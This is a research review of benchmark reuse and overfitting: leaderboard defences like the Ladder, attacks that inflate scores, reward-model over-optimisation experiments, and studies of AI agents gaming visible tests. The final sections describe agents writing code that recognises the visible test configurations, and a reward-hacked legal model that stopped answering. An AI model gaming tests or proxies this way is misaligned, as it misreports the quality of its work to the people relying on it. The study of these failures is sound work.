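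The proof uses differential privacy, a property originally designed to protect individuals in a database. An algorithm has this property if replacing any one data point barely changes the probability of any output. The analyst therefore cannot learn much about the chance features of particular items, even by doing further calculations on the outputs. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) notes that users do not need to understand any of this, since they query the data as they would an ordinary held-out set.

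In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although its reported accuracy could be off by as much as the threshold, which was 4 points. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the 10,000 variables a weak real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. Both experiments used smaller parameter values than the proof requires, so they don't test the formal guarantee. They do show that the method can work on a modest data set.

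Thresholdout is awkward to apply to language models, which usually have no training score comparable to their test score. Dwork and colleagues point out that any other estimate can replace the training score, so an evaluator could use results on a public practice set.

An evaluator can answer every query by adding noise to each score. According to *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), about √k/α² items are then enough to keep the error of k adaptive answers below α, whereas exact scores can require about k/α². For 10,000 submissions, noise reduces the number of items needed by a factor of 100, ignoring constant factors. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no method that runs in a reasonable time can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries on a test of n items. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data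 Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic method, which adds no random noise, fail after roughly n queries.

### The Ladder

A competition's leaderboard shows only each team's best score, so it doesn't need an accurate score for every submission. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm therefore releases much less information. It scores each new submission privately. If the score beats the team's previous best by at least a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

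With a margin of 2 points, the published score can rise only about 50 times, however many submissions a team makes. A list of when those rises occurred and how large they were records all the feedback the team received. There are far fewer such lists than sequences of 1,000 exact scores, so an evaluator can again apply Hoeffding's inequality to every model the team might have submitted. The resulting error is at most about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which hardly depends on the number of submissions. The Ladder uses no randomness, but Cohen and colleagues' result does not apply to it because it does not answer every query.

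The Ladder's guarantee is still too loose to be much use for small tests. By Blum and Hardt's formula, a Ladder with a 2-point margin needs about 800,000 items to keep its error within 4 points at 95% confidence over 1,000 submissions. With the same number of submissions, the majority-vote attack with flips can inflate an exactly reported score by 4 points only if the test has fewer than about 63,000 items. The comparison favours the Ladder at a million submissions, when it needs about 1.25 million items but the attack can inflate exact scores by 4 points on a test of 63 million.

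*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced the error from about n^(−1/3) to about n^(−0.4) by adding randomness. On 10,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error falls from 4.6 points to 2.5 points. No leaderboard can get the error below about √(log k / n), even for models fixed in advance.

In practice the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets the margin automatically, at roughly one standard error of the difference between two submissions. They attacked it on 4,000 labels and strengthened the attack by combining only the random lists that had set new records. The published score rose no higher than the expected best score of k random lists. Each new record makes the next one harder to set, so the attacker collects only about log k useful lists, compared with about k/2 when every score is public.

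This version also did little harm to honest participants. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's exact scores, and the few changes among the top ten were not statistically significant.

A team with several accounts can collect several sets of records. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, which removes the advantage of extra accounts.

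### Why the worst case may be rare

Ordinary participants seem to cause far less overfitting than the attack could, since *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over one hundred Kaggle competitions. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers are in effect running the Ladder themselves if they respond only when a new model clearly beats the previous best.

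Scores are also harder to inflate when each item has more possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that to inflate a score by the same small amount, an attacker needs at least on the order of m times as many submissions with m possible answers as with two. Random guesses among many answers are seldom right, so their score gives the attacker little information about any one item.

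They then attacked ImageNet, a photo-classification benchmark with 1,000 categories, using 50,000 test images. They started from a model that was about 75% accurate and used its predictions to narrow down the likely answers for each image. Their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. On a yes-or-no test of the same size, the majority-vote formula gives a gain of 10 points. The comparison is rough, because one attack starts from a good model and the other from guesswork, but it suggests that ImageNet has held up under reuse partly because it has so many categories. A multiple-choice test with four options would be much less protected in this way.

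*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that real models tend to resemble one another. Two models that get almost the same items right and wrong benefit about equally from luck, so choosing between them inflates the score less than choosing between two random lists.

### Several criteria and many rankings

The Ladder explanation assumes that everyone agrees on which model is best. But many language model benchmarks report several criteria, such as mathematics, coding and safety, which users weigh differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this can remove most of the protection against overfitting.

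In their setting, a developer submits a model and a user chooses a weighting of d criteria. The evaluator reports only the best weighted score so far, as on an ordinary leaderboard. For a fixed level of accuracy and confidence, the number of items required in the worst case is

- of order log k, for any fixed number of criteria
- of order √k, once the number of criteria exceeds a constant times log k.

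In between, the requirement grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. An evaluator would also need order √k to answer every adaptive query with added noise, so in the worst case, reporting only the best score no longer reduces the requirement.

The reason is that many more submissions can set a record. Suppose three models are submitted in turn, with accuracies on two tasks of 90% and 10%, then 60% and 60%, then 10% and 90%. If both tasks always count equally, the second model sets a record and the third does not. If users may choose the weights, the third model also sets a record for anyone who cares mainly about the second task. Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the largest number of models that can successively become best by a given margin, each under some permitted weighting.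 It can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

An attacker can use these records to learn almost anything about the hidden items. The attacker starts each submission with a set of scores that is sure to win under one weighting, then adds a small component whose average on the hidden items they want to know. The submission wins whatever that average is, so the published record reveals the average. Publishing only the name of the leading model does not prevent this. The attacker can submit two models at a time, one containing the unknown average and the other a known threshold, and find the average by adjusting the threshold according to which model wins.

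Restricting the weightings helps a great deal. If users can rank models on just one criterion at a time, frontier capacity grows only in proportion to the number of criteria. The worst case then reaches order √k only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

Allouah and Duchi also propose a defence, the Frontier Ladder. It keeps a new model's scores only if they beat all the retained ones by a margin under some permitted weighting. It adds noise both to this decision and to the scores it keeps. It has to consider every permitted weighting because a model that scores poorly under one may be the best under another that is requested later. With few criteria, the method needs close to the theoretical minimum amount of data. With many, an evaluator does better to just add noise to the best score under each requested weighting. Whether a simpler method could preserve useful comparisons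 on tests of realistic size is an open question.

### The attack on language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested the danger using archived results from four benchmarks. HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite are versions of a suite that covers a range of language tasks. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, and the Open LLM Leaderboard compared models with downloadable weights. For each benchmark, they used some items to choose two good models with complementary mistakes. They split the rest into a reused test, which supplied the feedback, and a held-out test, which they used only at the end.

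The attacker submitted routers, which send each prompt to one of the two models. These routers chose at random, so their choices did not reflect which model would do better. The attacker combined the most promising routers into a final one by majority vote.

Allouah and Duchi ran the same routers under two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the leaderboard revealed an overall score only if it was a new record. With Pareto feedback, it revealed a router's scores on all criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on one. The attacker could make 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi repeated each attack 250 times with different divisions of the items.

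The score gap is the largest difference during an attack between the best published overall score and the best score on the held-out test. The table gives its 90th percentile, in percentage points. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the genuine models on the reused test but not on the held-out test.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Items reused | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, single score | False winners, Pareto | False winners, single score |
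|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95% | 49% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out test in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, final routers under Pareto feedback ranked, on average, between first and second on the reused test and between fifth and sixth on the held-out one.

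Tests this small would show some score gap even without an attack, so the difference between the two kinds of feedback is more informative than either figure alone. That difference arises because Pareto feedback reveals more scores. On HELM Capabilities, it revealed the scores of about 1,000 random routers on average, compared with about two under single-score feedback.

This leaderboard published every new record, however small the improvement, so its high rates of false winners under single-score feedback do not show that the Ladder fails. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate fell to 8% with a single score but only to 67% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but hid some real improvements.

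Few developers would submit 32,768 random routers to a leaderboard, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and then checking the gains on fresh items. Still, their results mean that evidence that single-score leaderboards hold up well does not automatically carry over to benchmarks where developers can follow many rankings at once.

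### Training on part of a benchmark

A developer who has the test items can skip all this and train on them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) ask how many of a benchmark's component datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model at the top. They treat the benchmark as an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are candidates, so training on a dataset is like bribing a voter to rank one candidate higher.

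How many datasets a developer must improve on to catch the leader depends on how the benchmark combines its results. Suppose a model averages 70% over 57 datasets and the leader averages 80%. Under the arithmetic mean, the model has to gain 57 × 10 = 570 points in total. If training raises its scores on its weakest datasets from 60% to 100%, it gains 40 points on each and needs 15 of them. Mean win rate instead takes the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset and averages it over the datasets. A huge gain on one dataset then counts for no more than narrowly overtaking every other model there, so the developer has to improve the model on many more datasets.

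Gordienko and colleagues calculated the minimum for each model on two benchmarks. They used 22 models scored by HELM on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and 4,507 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the median across models.

| Rule for combining results | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
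| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Pairwise majority means that the top model must do at least as well as each rival on at least half the datasets.

The medians describe a typical model, but developers with a strong model have more to gain from cheating and need a smaller improvement to reach the top. On MMLU, 14% of the models could rank first under the arithmetic mean by training on five subjects or fewer, compared with 5% under mean win rate. With only 22 models, these percentages are very uncertain.

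Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest sufficient set of datasets is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, since standard optimisation software found the exact answer for both benchmarks.

The calculation assumes that training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100% and changes nothing else. Real contamination often raises scores by less and can make a model worse at other tasks, so a developer would probably need more datasets than the table shows. Under mean win rate, adding or removing other models can also change the order of two models whose own scores have not changed. Partly for this reason, HELM Capabilities replaced HELM's original mean win rate with the mean score in 2025.

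## Experiments on language models optimised against reward models

Optimising a language model against a reward model usually improves its answers at first and makes them worse later. Researchers have found this pattern with several training methods, and two studies found it when people judged the answers. A larger reward model, more preference data or a group of reward models can delay the decline, but none of these has reliably prevented it.

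### An early experiment with human judges

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI language models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries, then used reinforcement learning to optimise a policy against it. To find out how far they could optimise before the summaries got worse, they trained several policies with KL penalties of different strengths. People then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

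Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, people liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

That test used an early version of the reward model, but later versions had faults too. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy could therefore gain reward by writing more than people wanted.

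Stiennon and colleagues also optimised against ROUGE, a traditional score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and much lower than with the reward models. Their results also show that a proxy that helps to compare weak models can be useless for comparing better ones. ROUGE agreed with people about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only on examples, but about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from models trained with human feedback.

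Each point on such a curve takes many human comparisons, so it is expensive to test whether other factors matter, such as the size of the reward model.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge. They started from a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations to follow instructions. This policy generated pairs of responses to a wide range of prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted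 all the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten sampled answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single questions are erratic like this, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, which shows that it too is a fallible stand-in for human judgement.

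### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and take different values in the two formulas. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

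To find the peak, one sets the slope of the curve to zero. For best-of-n sampling, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

All the gain has gone at d = α/β, which is twice as far from the start. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = β × e^(α/β − 1).

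Here the gain disappears at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, which are not from the experiment, the peak is at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. That corresponds to about 1,400 draws under the usual formula for best-of-n sampling.

| Draws (n) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
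| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

The first ten draws give 72% of the greatest possible gain, and going from 1,400 draws to 60,000 loses only 7% of it, so sampling too much here mainly wastes computing power.

Reinforcement learning can do more damage because it can move the policy much further from its starting point. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality would peak at 20 nats and fall back to its initial level at 148 nats. One of the summarising policies that Stiennon and colleagues examined was about 250 nats away.

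Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula before testing it at up to 60,000 draws, and it predicted the new gold scores well. Their formula for reinforcement learning has not been tested as strictly, because they chose it after seeing the data. It also cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

### The effects of size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave better results under both methods. For best-of-n sampling, α and β changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size and only β fell. Even a small fall in β matters because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.35 would move the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raise its height from 1.8 to 2.2.

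More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and training data. Validation accuracy seems to be a poorer guide, since *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality.

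Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy score and quality was also nearly the same, although one might expect a larger policy to find the proxy's flaws faster. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

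Although the KL penalty is popular, the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the training early. It did raise the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

Their curves cover only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels. A mismatch between the labels and what people want could make over-optimisation worse, for example if people reward answers that merely look right. A reward model's errors may also correlate more strongly with another reward model's errors than with a person's. The curves also do not cover policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

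### Inconsistent judges

The gold model's labels were always consistent, but people often disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices. An experiment in *AlpacaFarm* (2023) shows why this inconsistency matters. Sixteen crowdworkers supplied comparisons for training a 7-billion-parameter model, and human judges then compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. As optimisation increased, the share of its answers that the judges preferred rose and then fell.

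The researchers repeated the experiment using a single GPT-4 prompt instead of people for both the training labels and the final judgements, and this time quality did not fall. GPT-4 also rated best-of-1,024 sampling much higher than reinforcement learning, whereas people had preferred the trained policy's answers to the older model's 55% of the time and the best-of-1,024 answers 51% of the time. Yet GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human judges 68% of the time, slightly more often than another person did (66%). A judge can therefore match people well on single comparisons and still mislead researchers about how far to optimise.

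*AlpacaFarm* attributes the difference partly to how consistent the labels are. A single human judgement differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, while a single GPT-4 judgement differed from GPT-4's majority judgement 10% of the time. Inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. When the researchers used 13 different simulated judges and flipped some of the labels at random, the fall in quality returned. So quality probably peaks earlier with real human labels than it did in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

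### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model. It increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting policy. This amounts to giving each response an implicit reward of

τ × log(new probability / starting probability),

where τ again sets the price of drifting from the starting policy. Since there is no fixed scorer to exploit, one might hope to avoid over-optimisation.

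Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found over-optimisation even in methods that don't train a separate reward model. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven values of τ, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

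With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The policies with the loosest limits on KL divergence often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Correcting for length did not solve the problem, so the policies must have been exploiting other features as well.

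Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the experiment supports a hump-shaped curve without showing which formula is right. *RePO* (2025) reports a good fit for another direct method, using the average difference in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses in place of d.

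Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If A and B were equally probable before training, the training objective requires only that they be equally probable afterwards. A policy that gives each of them 50% satisfies it perfectly, but so does one that gives each of them 1% and the third response 98%, although nobody has judged the third response. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can shift probability to text that no judge has seen. All three methods did this in a small artificial environment.

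### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that one model scores too highly may not score too highly on the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

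| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Flawed | 6, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.8 | 0 | −0.5 |

A single large error is enough to make the flawed response win on the mean. The two cautious rules reject it.

The experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. In half of the experiment, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious rule led to any over-optimisation up to 12,500 draws, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

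In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough and caused almost no loss of quality. A single proxy needed a coefficient 20 times as large, which considerably limited the final result. Ensembles require extra training and computation, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports similar gold scores from one reward model with three separate output layers and from three full models.

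Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. The proxies in the earlier experiment all started from the same pretrained language model, so they could easily share its weaknesses. The researchers therefore pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and trained five reward models from each. On ordinary validation data, all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate. But two of them with different pretraining picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

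Pretraining an ensemble's reward models separately improved results. On Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common with single reward models and rarest with separately pretrained ensembles.

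Some faults survived in every ensemble, because all its members had them:

- When the goal was helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to about 50%.
- When the goal was a good summary, summaries became twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the post doubled as well.
- When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

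Disagreement between the members of a reward model ensemble is a useful warning only if they fail in different ways. Far from their training data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Consistent with this, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the optimised policy approaches the one that is best for the average reward model. That is the right policy if individual errors cancel out, but adding members does not remove a bias they all share.

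The larger reward model, which served as a judge, was also trained on the same comparisons as the proxies. A second judge, the language model PaLM 2, was not, and its judgements showed more cases in which quality fell during reinforcement learning. Experiments that judge a policy with a model trained on the proxy's data are therefore likely to underestimate the harm from over-optimisation.

### How much optimisation the data can support

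A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much more. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the greatest gain in true quality that any method can achieve grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Whichever is scarcer, the data or the optimisation budget, sets the limit, and adding more of the other cannot make up for the shortage.

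Their model treats the true rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant, so a larger p means that comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for others. The starting policy chooses without any knowledge of the rewards. The exact bound is

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

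The proof handles the two limits separately. For the KL budget, it starts from the fact that the gain of a blindly chosen response is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A standard inequality from information theory then implies that a policy within K nats of the starting one gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 on average, for any positive t. This limit is tightest when the two terms are equal, at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K).

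For the data, the proof counts responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The policy knows nothing about any other response, so it can expect no gain from choosing one. The best it can do is to pick the best of the 2pM it has information about, and the highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. (The 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing an unknown response instead.)

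A developer can get close to this bound by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks those responses completely. Since the logarithm of √M is half that of M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and pM are large.

The budget K should therefore be about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation for no possible benefit. Ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats. In best-of-n sampling, where K is about log n − 1, the number of draws can therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Collecting more data raises the ceiling on quality only modestly. If p is 1%, going from 30,000 comparisons to 3 million raises it by about 31%.

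To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. They then checked how well different functions of M fitted these scores. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each function explains, for the smallest proxy with error-free labels.

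| Function of M | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely separate √(log M) from log M, because the two functions have almost the same shape over the range of M in the experiment. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted best, and with error-free labels its R² was 0.989 and 0.972. The pattern also held after reweighting the sampled responses to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning.

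The rule for choosing K has much less support than the formula for the peak's height. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, and the fits describe the peak's height, not the KL divergence at which it occurs. The bound implies only that extra optimisation brings no further gain, not that quality falls. Any fall comes from faults in the particular proxy. Aouad and colleagues did not use human judges or train any policies, and they suggest both as next steps.

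### A legal model that stopped answering

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) studied a proxy that scored answers to legal questions by their length and by how many case citations and legal terms they contained. A learned reward model at least begins as a rough guide to quality, but this proxy was hardly a guide at all. Sahoo and Shenk used reinforcement learning to optimise Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, against the proxy, and tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions from 16 legal reasoning tasks.

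During training, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward, which was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 50% to 7.2%, because the trained model gave a properly marked answer to only 10.9% of the questions, compared with 90% before training. The original model had been right only slightly more often than wrong, so its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The trained model had a similar true reward because it rarely answered.

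Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under a proxy like this one, which gives no reward for answering. But their experiment doesn't show that the model learned to avoid answering. The model had to put its answer at the end of a response of at most 256 tokens, while the proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits within that limit. By the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so the limit may have cut off many answers. A new test with a higher limit would settle the question. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but this is based on only about 35 answers.

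They had also designed a warning score to detect responses that looked expert without being correct. They built it from the same three features as the proxy, and in practice it depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the warning score no longer separated right answers from wrong or missing ones. The problem was immediately clear from the plain count of answered questions, which the proxy did not reward.

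## Experiments on AI agents that optimise against visible tests

AI agents that revise code to raise a visible score often produce code that does much worse on hidden tests. This happens even when nobody asks them to exploit the tests, and giving them more attempts does not reliably help. The newest models cheat less in some evaluations, but cheating rates depend heavily on the tasks.

In these experiments, an agent is a language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the results and tries again. Researchers give it a visible score to improve, then measure the finished program on hidden tests as a proxy for its true quality.

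### Hill-climbing on GPU programs

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up small programs for graphics processors (GPUs). The 22 tasks came from scientific computing and cryptography.

Each run was a hill-climbing loop. The model received the task description, the best program so far and detailed feedback, and wrote a new version. The system ran this version on three configurations, such as three problem sizes, and scored its speed as a share of the hardware's limit. A wrong result on any configuration made the score zero. A new version that beat the best so far replaced it. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program on a held-out configuration. The task descriptions required programs to work for any configuration, and the models received no instruction to game the test.

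In 53 of 65 runs, the final program scored at least 5% higher than the original on the visible configurations. In 16 of these runs (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration. Ten programs were slower there than the original, two gave wrong results and four were at most 2% faster. In three runs that Gallego traced round by round, the visible and held-out scores moved together at first. After a version with specialised code became the best so far, the visible score kept rising, but the held-out result became worse than the original's.

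### How selection favours code that recognises the test

In one cryptographic task, one parameter equalled 2 in every visible configuration and 3 in the held-out one. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast code path for the value 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its explanation, and left a slow general path for all other values. The program became 8.1 times as fast on the visible configurations and 10% slower than the original on the held-out one. The task description had forbidden hardcoding such values, and the program complied by reading the value at run time and then choosing a path.

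An optimisation loop can overfit to visible tests without any intention to cheat. Suppose one change makes a program 30% faster everywhere, while another doubles its speed on the visible configurations but slows it down elsewhere. The loop selects the second change because it measures speed only on the visible configurations.

Selection can have the same effect without any explicit check. In another task, Opus 4.7 rewrote some shared code and doubled the program's speed on the visible test. The held-out configuration used that code five times as often, which exhausted the processor's fastest memory and slowed the program to a third of its original speed. The held-out case did not appear in the model's reasoning.

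Three task descriptions accidentally disclosed the held-out configuration, and four winning programs contained a special route for it. These programs passed the held-out test, so Gallego counted them as successes, and the 30% figure excludes them. Gallego then repeated the three tasks with and without the disclosure. The special routes that depended on the disclosure disappeared when it was removed. The number of programs that passed rose only from seven of nine to eight, because general code usually worked too. But in one task, the speed of GPT-5.5's program on the held-out configuration fell from 2.3 times the original to 0.68 times.

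### Separating gaming from ordinary overfitting

A gain can fail to carry over for innocent reasons, so Gallego had an AI auditor, Claude Fable 5, examine the full record of each failed run. The auditor followed fixed rules and had to support each verdict with specific code or hardware measurements. It mainly checked whether the program's behaviour depended on which configuration it was running.

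| Cause of failure | Programs | What the auditor found |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised code | 9 | Fast code for the visible configurations and neglected code for others |
| Error in untested code | 2 | Wrong results from code that no visible configuration used |
| Overfitted strategy | 3 | A general method that happened to suit the visible sizes or data |
| No room to improve | 2 | The original program was already close to the hardware's limit |

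One overfitted program handled evenly spread data well but slowed down when a few values dominated. Its method suited the data in the visible tests, although the code contained no check for particular data.

A second AI auditor, which did not see the first one's verdicts, graded 21 programs (the 16 failures and five with special routes). It chose the same category as the first auditor for 15 programs, and agreed on whether the program was gamed or benign for 18. Specialised code and overfitting are not clearly separated, and the two auditors disagreed about the program that slowed to a third of its speed.

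Gallego attributes the 30% failure rate to spontaneous gaming, which overstates the audit's findings. Only 11 of the 53 wins (21%) failed because of specialised or untested code. One of those 11 failed because a constant was wrong by 5 parts in 2³³, which looks more like an ordinary slip that the visible tests could not catch. However, the four programs with special routes for the disclosed configurations gamed the test without failing it.

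The rates are also rough, because Gallego used one type of chip and ran each model once per task. When Gallego repeated three of the Opus runs, one win did not recur. The cryptographic program above again lost about 10% of its held-out speed, but because of a different specialisation.

### How much feedback can inflate a score

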